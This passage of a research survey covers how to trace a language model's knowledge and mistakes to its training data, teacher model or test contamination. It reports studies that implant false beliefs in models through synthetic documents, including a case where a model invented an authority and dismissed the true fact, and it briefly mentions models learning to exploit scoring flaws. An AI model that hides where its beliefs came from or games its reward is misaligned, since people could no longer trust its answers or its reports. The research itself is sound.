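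The likely reason is that the student trains on text it writes itself. The teacher can correct the first wrong token whenever the student reaches the seventh item, but it can guide the rest of the string only after the student has written that wrong token, which almost never happens at first.

Two experiments with database queries fit this explanation. In the first, the teacher sometimes changed a 1 to a 2, a single-token error, and students trained with forward KL eventually made the same change at about the teacher's rate. In the second, the teacher sometimes added "This query returns the requested information" after a query. Students trained with forward KL learned to keep writing after the query in about a quarter of samples, but never reproduced the sentence. A student that already wrote the sentence in 2.5% of samples wrote it in 8.7% after training with reverse KL.

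These results limit the use of planted errors as markers. A developer might plant a fictitious entry in a model's answers to catch imitators, as mapmakers did with invented places. If a rival model never produces the entry, its developer may still have used distillation. The rival might only invent other entries unusually often where the planted one would appear, which is weak evidence because models invent entries anyway. A one-token marker, such as a wrong digit, is more likely to be copied, but an unrelated model is also more likely to produce it by chance. Longer markers should work better against a developer that trains on the original model's written answers, because those answers contain the whole marker.

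### Identifying the teacher

A student can inherit more than mistakes. Researchers have also tried to identify a model's teacher from its style, its grammar and the text it predicts well. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise which model wrote a text. In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) used patterns of grammar to match students with teachers. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a student with an earlier version of itself.

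| Method | Candidates | Controls | Correct (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 | Same prompts for every model; shuffled and paraphrased text; limits on length and formatting in a test of four smaller models | 97.1% (20%) |
| Grammar | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Gemma 2 9B | Same student model and tasks for every teacher; comparison with methods based on wording | 51–71%, depending on the task (20%) |
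| Earlier version, students trained by the researchers | Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-OSS 120B, Gemma 3 27B | Test questions from a different collection than the training questions; a limit on answer length | 19 of 19 students (25%) |
| Earlier version, published students | Ten models, including DeepSeek-R1, o1, o3 and three Claude models | Two collections of questions; a limit on answer length | 7 of 7 students (10%) |

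The style classifier does not depend only on formatting or sentence structure. After the researchers shuffled the words in each response, a retrained classifier was still right 88.9% of the time. Accuracy was 91.4% on responses that another model had paraphrased, but only 58.1% on summaries.

This classifier identifies which model wrote a text, but not which other model's outputs that model was trained on. However, models do pick up style from their training data. Sun and colleagues trained the same base model separately on responses from Llama and from Gemma, and a classifier could tell the two resulting models apart 98.9% of the time. When they instead trained two different models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, the classifier's accuracy in telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where 50% is chance.

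A resemblance in style doesn't show which model learned from which. When Sun and colleagues made a classifier assign Grok's responses to one of five other models, it chose ChatGPT for 82.8%. That might mean xAI trained Grok on ChatGPT's text, but the classifier had to choose one of the five. It also assigned 55.9% of ChatGPT's responses to Microsoft's Phi 4, which ChatGPT cannot have learned its style from because Phi 4 is newer.

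Wadhwa and colleagues trained students from GPT-2, a small and old model, on each teacher's answers and then tried to identify the teacher from the student's output. Similarity of wording was almost useless. So was perplexity, as Gemma predicted its own student's summaries worse than those of other teachers' students. Sequences of four parts of speech, such as article, adjective, noun and preposition ("the old lighthouse at"), worked better. They identified the teacher 71% of the time for summaries of medical papers, but only 51% of the time for one set of science questions. With five candidates, that is well above chance but too unreliable for accusing a particular company.

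The third method is more accurate because it allows for text that is easy for any model to predict. Rawat and colleagues collect answers from each candidate teacher, then measure how well the student and its earlier version predict them:

score = earlier version's average loss − student's average loss

Suppose training lowers a student's loss on teacher X's answers from 1.20 to 0.90, and its loss on teacher Y's answers from 0.80 to 0.75. The student still predicts Y's answers better, but X is the likelier teacher because the loss on X's answers fell much more (0.30 against 0.05). When the researchers used only the student's loss after training, they identified the right teacher for just 29% of the students that Llama had taught, and for none of the others. Comparing the losses before and after training let them identify each of three teachers after training a student on just 32 examples.

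The method needs the student's probabilities and a suitable earlier version of the student. It failed completely on the published students when it used only DeepSeek-R1's final answers without the written reasoning, which many companies hide. In another test, unusual instructions during distillation reduced the method's accuracy to 50%.

A ranking always puts some candidate first, even if the real teacher is not on the list, so Rawat and colleagues accept a match only if the leading candidate is far enough ahead of the second. When they set the required margin using other students of the same teachers, they correctly detected distillation in 13 of the 19 students and raised no false alarms after removing the true teacher from the list. When they set it without any students of the teacher in question, as an investigator facing an unfamiliar teacher would have to, they raised false alarms in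 5 of 19 cases.

The researchers also applied the method to QwQ-32B, which Alibaba released two months after DeepSeek-R1. R1 ranked well ahead of the other candidate teachers. The researchers treat the result as preliminary because the candidates may have learned from one another, and QwQ could have learned from one of R1's students rather than from R1 itself.

### When unrelated models resemble each other more than relatives

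The strongest reason to doubt a diagnosis based on resemblance is that two models trained separately on similar data can be more alike than a model and its own descendant. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the outputs of Pythia 1.4B with those of other models. The similarity was 0.798 with a separately trained Pythia model, whose data came from the same collection with duplicates removed, but only 0.771 with one of Pythia 1.4B's own fine-tuned descendants. An existing test based on such scores would have given a *p*-value of about one in 100,000 for the two separately trained models, wrongly indicating that they were related.

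Kuditipudi and colleagues propose looking for traces of the order of a model's training data. Developers usually shuffle the data, so two training runs on the same documents have different orders. Models tend to remember recent examples better than earlier ones. If model B descends from model A, it should predict text from late in A's training slightly better than text from early in it. If B was trained separately, even on identical documents, its predictions should be unrelated to A's order.

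The test has three main steps:

1. Take a random sample of A's training examples and record when A saw each one.
2. Measure how much better B predicts each example than an unrelated reference model does. This allows for some texts being easier to predict than others.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between these results and the order of the examples. A positive correlation is evidence that B descends from A.

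Because the original order was random, the researchers can calculate exactly how often an unrelated model would produce a correlation this large. The correlations are tiny, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, but they become clear over enough examples. The researchers tested about 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models and obtained *p*-values of at most one in 100 million for all but six. Six control models, which had not trained in either of two Pythia orders, all had *p*-values above 0.1. The test also exposed an apparent mistake in the Pythia documentation, because a model that was documented as trained on the version without duplicates showed clear traces of the other version's order.

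This answers the objection about similar data, but only for someone who has A's training data in its original order. Developers have this for their own models but rarely publish it. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of just part of the data, such as the Wikipedia pages.

The models in the main test began with A's parameters and kept much of what those parameters stored. A distilled student may begin with entirely different parameters and learn only from A's answers. It might still inherit some trace of the order, because the researchers could detect the order in text that a model had generated, in some experiments from a few hundred tokens. But they did not test whether a student trained on such text would inherit the trace. A positive result is therefore strong evidence that B descends from A's training run, but B could still have learned its mistakes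 from A's answers if the result is negative.

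## Checking the verdict against known training data and model internals

Kuditipudi and colleagues could show that their test for descent worked because they knew the histories of the models they tried it on. Most of the diagnoses described so far lack such a check. If an investigator concludes that a commercial model learned the name Marta from a blog post, people outside the company can't confirm it, so they can't measure how often such conclusions are wrong. Estimating likelihood ratios also requires knowing what models were trained on. To find out how often a model repeats a novel's errors after training on the novel, someone has to train models on novels and count the errors they repeat.

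Researchers can control what a model learns from, and so know that part of its history, by training it from scratch, adding text to an existing model's training, or filtering text out of the training data, as the developers of some biology models did. Invented facts are especially useful because they can't appear elsewhere in the training data. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses invented people whose details are independent of one another, so a model can't work out someone's university from their birthplace and can only answer correctly from memory or by a lucky guess.

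### Facts stated once or in many ways

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, with details such as birth date, university and employer. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half the people, and tested the models on questions about the other half. The fine-tuning taught the models how to answer such questions but did not give them the answers to the test questions.

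The models could predict the biographies almost perfectly, but their ability to answer questions depended on how varied the biographies were.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five, worded differently, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| Five, worded identically, with the facts in different orders | 70% |
| Five, worded differently, with the facts in different orders | 96.6% |

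To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes to read facts from the models' internal activity. In models trained on one biography per person, the probe could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the model reached the word just before the employer's name. In models trained on five fully varied biographies per person, the probe succeeded nearly every time once the model had read the person's name. The first group had linked the employer to the preceding sentences instead of to the person. An ordinary question contains only the name, so it lacks the cue those models need.

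A model may learn to answer questions about a source better from descriptions of it than from the source itself. If the training data contains one copy of *The Salt Clerk* and a dozen reviews, the model may answer questions about the plot mainly because of the reviews. A wrong answer to a plain question is therefore poor evidence that the developer left the novel out of the training data. The effect is probably weaker for questions about a main character, since the novel itself mentions that character in many different sentences.

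The main results give the accuracy for each kind of fact but do not classify the wrong answers. With one biography per person, the models got 33% of birth dates right and did poorly on most other facts, probably because the birth date always came first after the name. Only exact matches counted as correct, so a date one day off scored the same as one from the wrong decade. We can't tell from these results whether the models tended to give common answers, other people's details or something else.

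*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) also found that variety mattered. The researchers trained existing models on invented events, described either in structured fact sheets or in documents such as news articles and blog posts. The fact sheets improved answers least, even though the models had almost memorised them. Scores also rose on events the researchers had left out of training, though by slightly less. The models may have learned what kinds of answer these invented stories tend to have, or the stories may have overlapped. A fair control model should therefore train on similar stories too. The main results report accuracy and loss, not the kinds of mistake the models made.

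### Exact copies and paraphrases in ordinary pretraining

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained pairs of models, with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters, on the same web text. They added book passages, biographies and test questions to the training data of one model in each pair, inserting each between 0 and 256 times. They chose the number of copies at random, so the inserted passages and those left out did not differ systematically, unlike old and new books.

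The researchers also trained models on paraphrases of the invented biographies instead of exact copies. When the prompt contained everything except one fact and offered a choice of answers, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on exact copies chose correctly 100% of the time, compared with 89% for the one trained on paraphrases. When the prompt gave only the person's name, the paraphrase model did better on biographies that appeared many times. The smaller paraphrase model could not write out the facts without answer choices.

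An investigator could use this difference by comparing a model's answers to a prompt that quotes the lead-in to a fact and a prompt that gives only a name. A model that does much better with the quotation is more likely to have learned from the exact text. But the *Hubble* experiment only partly represents secondary exposure, because its paraphrases preserved every fact in the original, whereas reviews leave out most of a book.

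The random insertions also show that a single copy of a text may leave little detectable trace. In the 1-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, the best of four membership tests had an AUC of only 0.52 (0.5 is chance) for passages from little-read books inserted once. The AUC rose to about 0.61 for 16 copies, 0.83 for 64 and 1.00 for 256. When the researchers inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the finished model did not retain them. A test can therefore come back negative even for a text that was repeated in the training data.

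Wei and colleagues expected models to memorise passages from popular books better, because people discuss those books more online. They found no noticeable difference in the smaller model and only a slight one in the larger model. This suggests that discussion of a book adds little to a model's memory of its exact wording.

The study mostly measures accuracy and loss, but it also examines some failures. When given a person's name and asked for the identification code in that person's biography, the models continued with a generic statement instead of a wrong code. So a model that has stored a detail but can't recall it may give a vague answer, and a study that collects only false details would miss that failure.

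### Descriptions instead of examples

Out-of-context reasoning means applying information from training that the prompt doesn't restate. *Taken out of context* (2023) reports tests of this using seven invented chatbots. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on descriptions of the chatbots, such as "Pangolin replies in German", but not on examples of their answers. They then named a chatbot in the prompt and checked whether GPT-3 behaved as described.

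After training on 300 identical copies of each description, GPT-3 was right at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training, a difference the researchers attribute to noise. With 300 paraphrases instead, accuracy reached 17%. A harder version required models to combine two documents, one linking a company to a chatbot and another describing the chatbot, and the best result was 9%. Models were better at recalling the descriptions than at acting on them.

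The main experiments measure accuracy without separating the possible causes of failure. Another chatbot, Aardvark, was supposed to answer with a country's telephone code. An answer in ordinary prose would suggest that the model had not worked out the task, while a wrong number would suggest that it did not know the code.

A later experiment produced a more distinctive mistake. The researchers trained one group of Llama 7B models on all the descriptions and a control group on the same descriptions without Pangolin's. They then rewarded both groups for positive film reviews, with a reward about ten times larger for writing in German. The models that had learned about Pangolin used German in 88% of replies, while the control models never discovered the larger reward. Afterwards, the first group also tended to answer in German when the prompt named a different chatbot. The comparison with the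 control models shows that the English descriptions were responsible, though an outsider who saw only these replies might suspect too much German text in the training data.

The researchers also tested how GPT-3 handles conflicting sources. Two fictitious news outlets gave different descriptions of each chatbot, and other training text confirmed one outlet more often than the other. When the more reliable outlet was right at least 75% of the time, GPT-3 repeated that outlet's descriptions in 92–100% of tests on new chatbots. The number of documents containing an error may therefore be a poor guide to whether a model repeats it, because a model could repeat a mistake from a usually accurate source instead of a correct statement from an unreliable one.

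### Facts implanted through synthetic documents

Of these experiments, those that implant false facts come closest to analysing mistakes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had language models write tens of thousands of documents that treated a false statement as true, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 of these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

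Another model judged whether each answer fitted the implanted fact or the true one, and the researchers discarded unclear answers. This method detects the expected mistake but no others. Slocum and colleagues found that the implanted fact also affected answers to questions that did not mention it, such as requests to write code for an oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Training a model to accept a false law of gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

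The same model used the false law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A mistake can therefore come from training documents even if the model makes it only in some tasks. Asking the model to think for longer rarely helped. In one case, Qwen3 32B acknowledged that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still recommended 450°F.

An investigator could test the lighthouse figure in the novel *The Salt Clerk* by asking the model how many steps the real lighthouse has and how long the climb takes. If the model answers 219 steps and also overestimates the climbing time, the false number has affected its wider picture of the lighthouse. If it gives the number only in response to wording from the novel, it may have stored little more than the sentence.

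Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact at the start of each prompt, to get it to accept any new fact supplied in the same way. On simple questions, the share of answers that followed a new fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% before training to 86% after training on 10,000 facts. In one example, the model invented an authority to support the false fact and dismissed the true one as outdated. Such inventions may have no source in the training data, so an investigator who searches for every false detail in an answer may be looking for documents that don't exist, even if the central mistake came from a real one.

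The researchers recorded whether answers cited the prompt as the source of the fact. Further training that penalized such answers made them less common. A model's explanation of where it learned something is weak evidence, because training can change the explanation without changing the source.

Training on documents about a single false fact also made the models worse at telling real things from invented ones. This could spoil the control questions about nonexistent novels, since a fine-tuned model might invent details more readily than the original. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes a different limit. It tested about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented exploiting flaws in a scoring system as compatible with good behaviour. Training on them did not protect a model from the wider misbehaviour that can follow when it learns to exploit such flaws.

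### Searching the training data

Reading trillions of words for every query would take too long, so tools that search published training data build an index first. A common kind, the suffix array, sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the words that follow it. To find a phrase, the program compares it with the text at the middle of the list, keeps the half where the phrase would be, and repeats the process on that half. Searching a trillion positions takes about 40 steps.

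Wei and colleagues used an index called Infini-gram to find and remove existing copies of the texts they planned to insert. For a text longer than 40 tokens, they searched for pieces half as long as the text, each starting a quarter of the text's length after the previous one. An 80-token text gives three 40-token pieces, starting at tokens 1, 21 and 41. This finds copies that differ at one end, which a search for the whole text would miss. They removed 7,540 documents, less than 0.002% of the total.

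To trace a mistake, an investigator should search the training data for the mistake's most distinctive part and variants of it. For the landlady's wrong name, the investigator could search for "Marta" near "boarding house" or "Quay Street", and should also search for "Oda" to see which name is more common. An exact search can miss different spellings, translations and damaged copies, so finding nothing does not prove that the information was absent. Finding the blog post shows that the model could have learned the name there, but another document might have influenced it more.

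### Estimating which documents mattered

Influence functions estimate how an answer would change if one training document counted slightly more. Let *f* be the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer, and *L* its loss on the document. In simplified form,

influence = −(gradient of *f*) × (curvature of the training loss)⁻¹ × (gradient of *L*)

A gradient measures how much a quantity changes when the model's parameters change slightly. The curvature measures how sharply the average training loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. Suppose a model has one parameter, the gradient of *f* is 2, the gradient of *L* is −3 and the curvature is 4. The influence is −2 × (1/4) × (−3) = 1.5, which is positive, so giving the document more weight makes the answer more likely. If the training loss is averaged over a million documents, one extra copy would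 raise *f* by about 1.5 millionths.

Real models have billions of parameters, so researchers have to approximate the curvature. Roger Grosse and others (2023) did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that a document's influence fell almost to zero if its key phrases were in the opposite order from those in the test sentence, which fits the reversal curse.

Laura Ruis and others (2024) compared the documents that influenced factual answers with those that influenced answers to mathematics problems. The most influential documents for a factual question often contained the answer, and different questions depended on different documents. For mathematics, the influential documents rarely contained the answer, but the same ones tended to influence many problems of one type, often because they demonstrated a method in formulas or code. A wrong name is therefore more likely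 to be traceable to a particular document than a wrong calculation, which may reflect a method learned from many documents.

Influence functions estimate the effect of slightly changing a document's weight in training, which can differ from the effect of deleting the document and retraining the model. If a thousand pages repeat the same mistake, each may have little influence even though together they caused the model to make it. An investigator could check the estimate by removing the whole group and retraining, as Liu and colleagues did with memorised passages, but this is practical only for small models.

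### Distinguishing guessed text from recalled text

In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) trained classifiers to recognise kinds of memorised text from a model's attention weights, which show how much the model draws on each earlier token. They used Pythia models and, like Prashanth and colleagues, counted a 64-token training sample as memorised if the model, given the first half, reproduced the second half exactly.

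The researchers labelled a memorised sample "guess" if simple rules showed that the first half largely determined the second, for example through repetition or counting. They labelled the other memorised samples "recall", and the rest "non-memorised". For each class they calculated the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The lowest F1 among the three classes was 89.0%, compared with 64.7% among the four classes in Prashanth and colleagues' scheme. Having fewer classes makes the task easier, but the three-class scheme still did better after the researchers adjusted for this.

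Prashanth and colleagues class memorised text that is rare and follows no template as recollection, and the classifiers often confused it with the other kinds of memorisation. Dentan and colleagues conclude that memorising text from only a few copies may be an illusion, which adds to the doubts about Prashanth and colleagues' estimate of how often it happens. But similar attention patterns do not show that two texts had similar numbers of copies. A model could use the same mechanism to recall a licence that appeared a thousand times in its training data and a paragraph that appeared ten times.

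For the same reason, a "recall" label can't show which training document the model learned the text from. The classifier would give the first line of *The Salt Clerk* the same label whether the model learned it from the novel or from a review. In addition, the labels come from rules about the text rather than independent knowledge of how the model produced it, and the experiments cover only one family of models.

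### Distinguishing the prompt from memory

In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a linear probe to detect whether a model took an answer from the prompt or from memory. The probe converts a weighted sum of the model's internal activations into a probability that the answer came from memory.

The researchers produced the training examples from Wikipedia passages:

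1. They asked the model about a name in the passage without showing it the passage.
2. If the model knew the name, they removed it from the passage, so the model had to use memory.
3. If the model did not know the name, they left it in, so the model had to use the prompt.
4. They asked the model to supply the name and recorded its internal activity.

On new passages, the probe reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of up to 0.96. Classifiers given only the text reached 0.65–0.68, so wording alone explains some of the probe's success but not most of it. The probe also did well on two other collections of questions without further training.

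The probe's score fell to 0.724 when the researchers placed the right answer in an unrelated passage before a question that the model could answer from memory. This suggests that the probe partly detects whether the answer appears in the prompt. The model might also have copied some answers from the passage, in which case the probe was right and the expected label was wrong.

Such a probe could help with the *Ulysses* summaries, where a model had both the full text and a memory of the book. It would need further testing first, because Brink and colleagues trained it on short factual answers. It also can't identify which training document an answer came from, because its "memory" class covers everything the model learned in training, including the novel, its reviews and another model's answers.

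### An experiment that would test the method directly

None of these experiments compares the mistakes of matched models trained on a source, on summaries of it, or on neither. *Hubble* comes closest, but its paraphrases keep all the facts, and it reports accuracy and loss. A more direct test could use 300 new, unpublished short books and three models with the same starting parameters, web text and training order.

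| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books 1–100 | Full text | Summaries and reviews | Neither |
| Books 101–200 | Summaries and reviews | Neither | Full text |
| Books 201–300 | Neither | Full text | Summaries and reviews |

Each book appears once in every condition, so an unusually predictable book can't favour one condition. Every model also trains on some of the books, which controls for the general improvement that Kirchenbauer and colleagues found on events left out of training.

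The books should contain arbitrary names and false statements about real places, like the lighthouse steps. The reviewers should introduce different errors, such as "Marta" for "Oda". The researchers should vary the number of copies and include both repeated and reworded reviews, since repetition and rewording affect what a model can recall. They should also check that the books don't share sentences. In *Hubble*, related examples from one language test ended up in different groups, and models scored above 50% on examples they had supposedly never seen.

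The researchers would fix the questions and coding rules before training, and ask each question both on its own and with passages leading up to the answer. Coders working blind would see each answer beside three unlabeled versions of the detail in random order: the book's, a reviewer's and a false one from another book. They would record which version, if any, the answer matched, and mark vague answers, refusals and near-verbatim slips separately.

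Suppose each condition has 300 books, and a planted error from the book appears for 90 books in the full-text condition, 6 in the summary condition and none in the condition with neither. The likelihood ratio for full text against summaries is 90/6, or 15. For full text against neither, it is probably at least 30, because finding no matches in 300 books puts the true rate below about 1%. A second team could then try to identify the training condition of new books from the coded mistakes alone. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

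A well-equipped university could run the experiment. Wei and colleagues needed about 1,130 A100 processor hours to train a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, so training three would take about 3,400 hours. They needed 7,620 hours for an 8-billion-parameter model. Repeating the experiment with different starting parameters would show whether the ratios hold beyond one set of models, and testing the models again after chat training would show which mistakes remain. A fourth model, trained only on answers from one of the others, would extend the comparison to distillation.

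## Using mistakes to judge capability tests

A high score on a capability test may mean that a model has the skill the test measures, or that the questions were in its training data and it memorized the answers. Changing a question can often show which, because a model that works out its answer should respond to the change, while one that relies on memory may still give the answer to the original question.

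*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes two cars that start 300 kilometres apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 kilometres an hour. They meet after about 2.3 hours (300/130). In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet. OpenAI's o1 got the altered version wrong.

A model that remembers an answer makes different mistakes from one that remembers a method. The table shows what each would answer if an evaluator also changed the distance to 260 kilometres.

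| Change to the question | Remembered answer | Remembered method | Worked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| New distance only | 2.3 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| New direction only | 2.3 hours | 2.3 hours | They never meet |
| Both | 2.3 hours | 2 hours | They never meet |

Only the last row separates all three. A remembered answer suggests that the model trained on that question, while a remembered method suggests only that it trained on many questions of the same type. Relying on a remembered method is a weakness in reasoning, but it isn't contamination (the presence of a test's questions or answers in the training data).

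### Experiments with altered questions

Yan and colleagues wrote 158 pairs of text questions in Chinese, changing a few words in each original so that it needed a different solution. DeepSeek-R1 scored 86% on the originals and 23% on the altered versions, while o1 fell from 86% to 30%. Across all the models, scores fell by an average of 52 percentage points. Models that wrote out long reasoning did no better on the altered versions than those that did not.

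The models might have treated the changes as typing errors and answered the original questions. To check, the researchers told the models that the questions were correct and to read them literally. The average gap was still 47 points, so treating the changes as errors explains little of it.

The researchers' choice of questions explains part of the gap. They picked originals that leading models could already solve, and 32 of the altered questions have no solution. A model that invents an answer to an unsolvable question may be guessing because post-training rewarded guesses, not because it remembers the original. But DeepSeek-R1 got at most 28% of the other 126 questions right, even assuming it missed all 32 unsolvable ones.

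*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on pairs of original and altered riddles. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the riddle needs no trick. The researchers gave nine models 30 such pairs, ten times each, and gave 100 people a few riddles each. To measure what the models remembered, they also showed each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word.

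| | Riddles continued almost word for word | Original riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Average of all nine models | 25% | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | Not tested | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is better evidence that the models relied on memory than the fall in scores alone. If the altered riddles were simply harder, we would not expect the models to do worse on those whose originals they remembered best.

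A model can remember a question and still answer correctly when the question is changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but got most of the altered ones right. Evidence that a model has seen a question before therefore doesn't show that it lacks the skill being tested.

Fascendini and colleagues found that 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick. They did not record how often the wrong answer was the original riddle's answer. A model that gives the original answer, such as that the horse is called Friday, probably remembers the riddle, while one that invents a different trick may know only how riddles usually work. The models also had to answer without extended reasoning, so the results may not apply to how people use models for harder problems.

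### Inconsistency without memorisation

A model can answer one version of a question correctly and another wrongly without having memorised either. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including the leading ones of late 2026, on 136 simple tasks, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. Each task had an original version and three variants, and each model answered every version six times.

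The top five models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. Their chance of answering all four versions correctly four times in a row was lower, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Much of this drop comes from requiring more correct answers. Gemini 4 Carbon had a 93.8% chance of answering a typical version correctly four times in a row. If its failures on the four versions were unrelated, it would pass all of them 77.4% of the time (0.938⁴). The actual figure was 80.5%, so its failures on different versions were only weakly related.

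If the models had memorised the originals, they should have done better on those than on the variants. The top 12 models' scores on the two sets differed by at most 4.5 points. This is to be expected, because the researchers had written the originals for the test.

The wrong answers also suggest that the model was not answering from memory. About 73% came from misreading an image. Only 8% came from solving the well-known version of an altered puzzle or accepting a false premise. These errors made up less than 1% of all answers, though the figure is approximate because another AI model classified the errors.

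Models from different companies often failed the same version of a task. In one spatial task, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three versions caused few errors. Something made that variant harder, although the researchers had checked that all four versions followed the same logic. An evaluator who tested only the original and that variant might have concluded that 15 models had memorised the original.

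The test exaggerates how often models fail at everyday tasks, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development. *FormInv* (2026), which tests whether models treat equivalent statements of a theorem alike, found that the nine models it tested became less consistent as the theorems got harder.

Rewording can make a question harder too. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), six models scored 20 points lower on law and ethics questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU when the researchers asked the questions indirectly. The models' having memorized the original questions could explain the drop, but so could the importance of exact wording in law. Rewording new questions in the same way would show how much of the drop came from the rewording.

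A model can give the familiar answer without having seen it in a test question. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), models counted the legs correctly in only about 2% of pictures of animals with an extra leg. The researchers conclude that the models mostly relied on what they already knew about animals. A model can learn that birds have two legs from almost any text about birds, so answering "two" for a three-legged bird is not evidence of contamination.

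### Errors that drift towards probable text

Another kind of mistake comes from training models to predict text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks, on tasks whose correct answer is improbable text and, to a lesser extent, on improbable inputs. They expected this even for tasks with fixed rules, where probability should not matter.

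One test used rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable one. With the much rarer 12-place cipher, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent English but has little to do with the message.

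McCoy and colleagues explain the drift using Bayes' rule. A model choosing the most probable output for a given input is in effect maximising

*P*(input | output) × *P*(output)

When GPT-4 counted a string of 29 letters, it answered 30, a number that occurs more often in ordinary text. Suppose the evidence from the string favours 29 over 30 by three to one, but 30 is five times as common in the training data. Multiplying the two gives odds of five to three in favour of 30. If the model could count perfectly, the evidence from the string would rule out 30, and it wouldn't matter how common 30 was in the training data.

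A model that fails a rare version of a task doesn't always give the answer to the common version. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and got 622.4. When asked to use a less familiar formula, multiplying 328 by 7/5 and adding 31, it answered 457.6. The correct answer was 490.2, so GPT-4 was wrong, but it didn't repeat the 622.4 from the familiar formula.

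Training models to reason reduced these effects. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues found that o1 could form acronyms from the second letters of words almost as reliably as from the first, something earlier models could not do. But its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable, and it used more on some rare tasks than on common ones even when its accuracy was the same.

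In models from late 2026, reasoning still helps more on some tasks than on others. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its consistency score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. An evaluator should therefore record the reasoning setting before interpreting a mistake. A drift towards common text shows the influence of the training data as a whole, but is little evidence of whether the model trained on a particular test.

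### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that developers have widely used to compare models. Each task comes from a real problem reported in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code from before the fix, and must write its own fix. It passes the task if its fix passes hidden tests taken from the original fix.

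By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published in February, investigated whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark. The audit covered the 138 tasks that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task separately, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

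They found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of the audited tasks.

| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions |
| Tests check features that the description leaves out | 18.8% | The original fix dealt with three problems, but the description covers only one |
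| Other flaws | 5.1% | – |

The auditors chose tasks that o3 found hard, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. They found 82 such tasks, or 16.4% of the 500, and the 362 tasks they didn't audit may contain more. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

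Because of these flaws, a model that fixes the problem but gives the function another name fails the task, even though it has made no mistake. A model that uses the required name has either guessed it or learned it somewhere. If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible without such knowledge, a model without it could score at most 83.6%. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which was one of the first signs of contamination.

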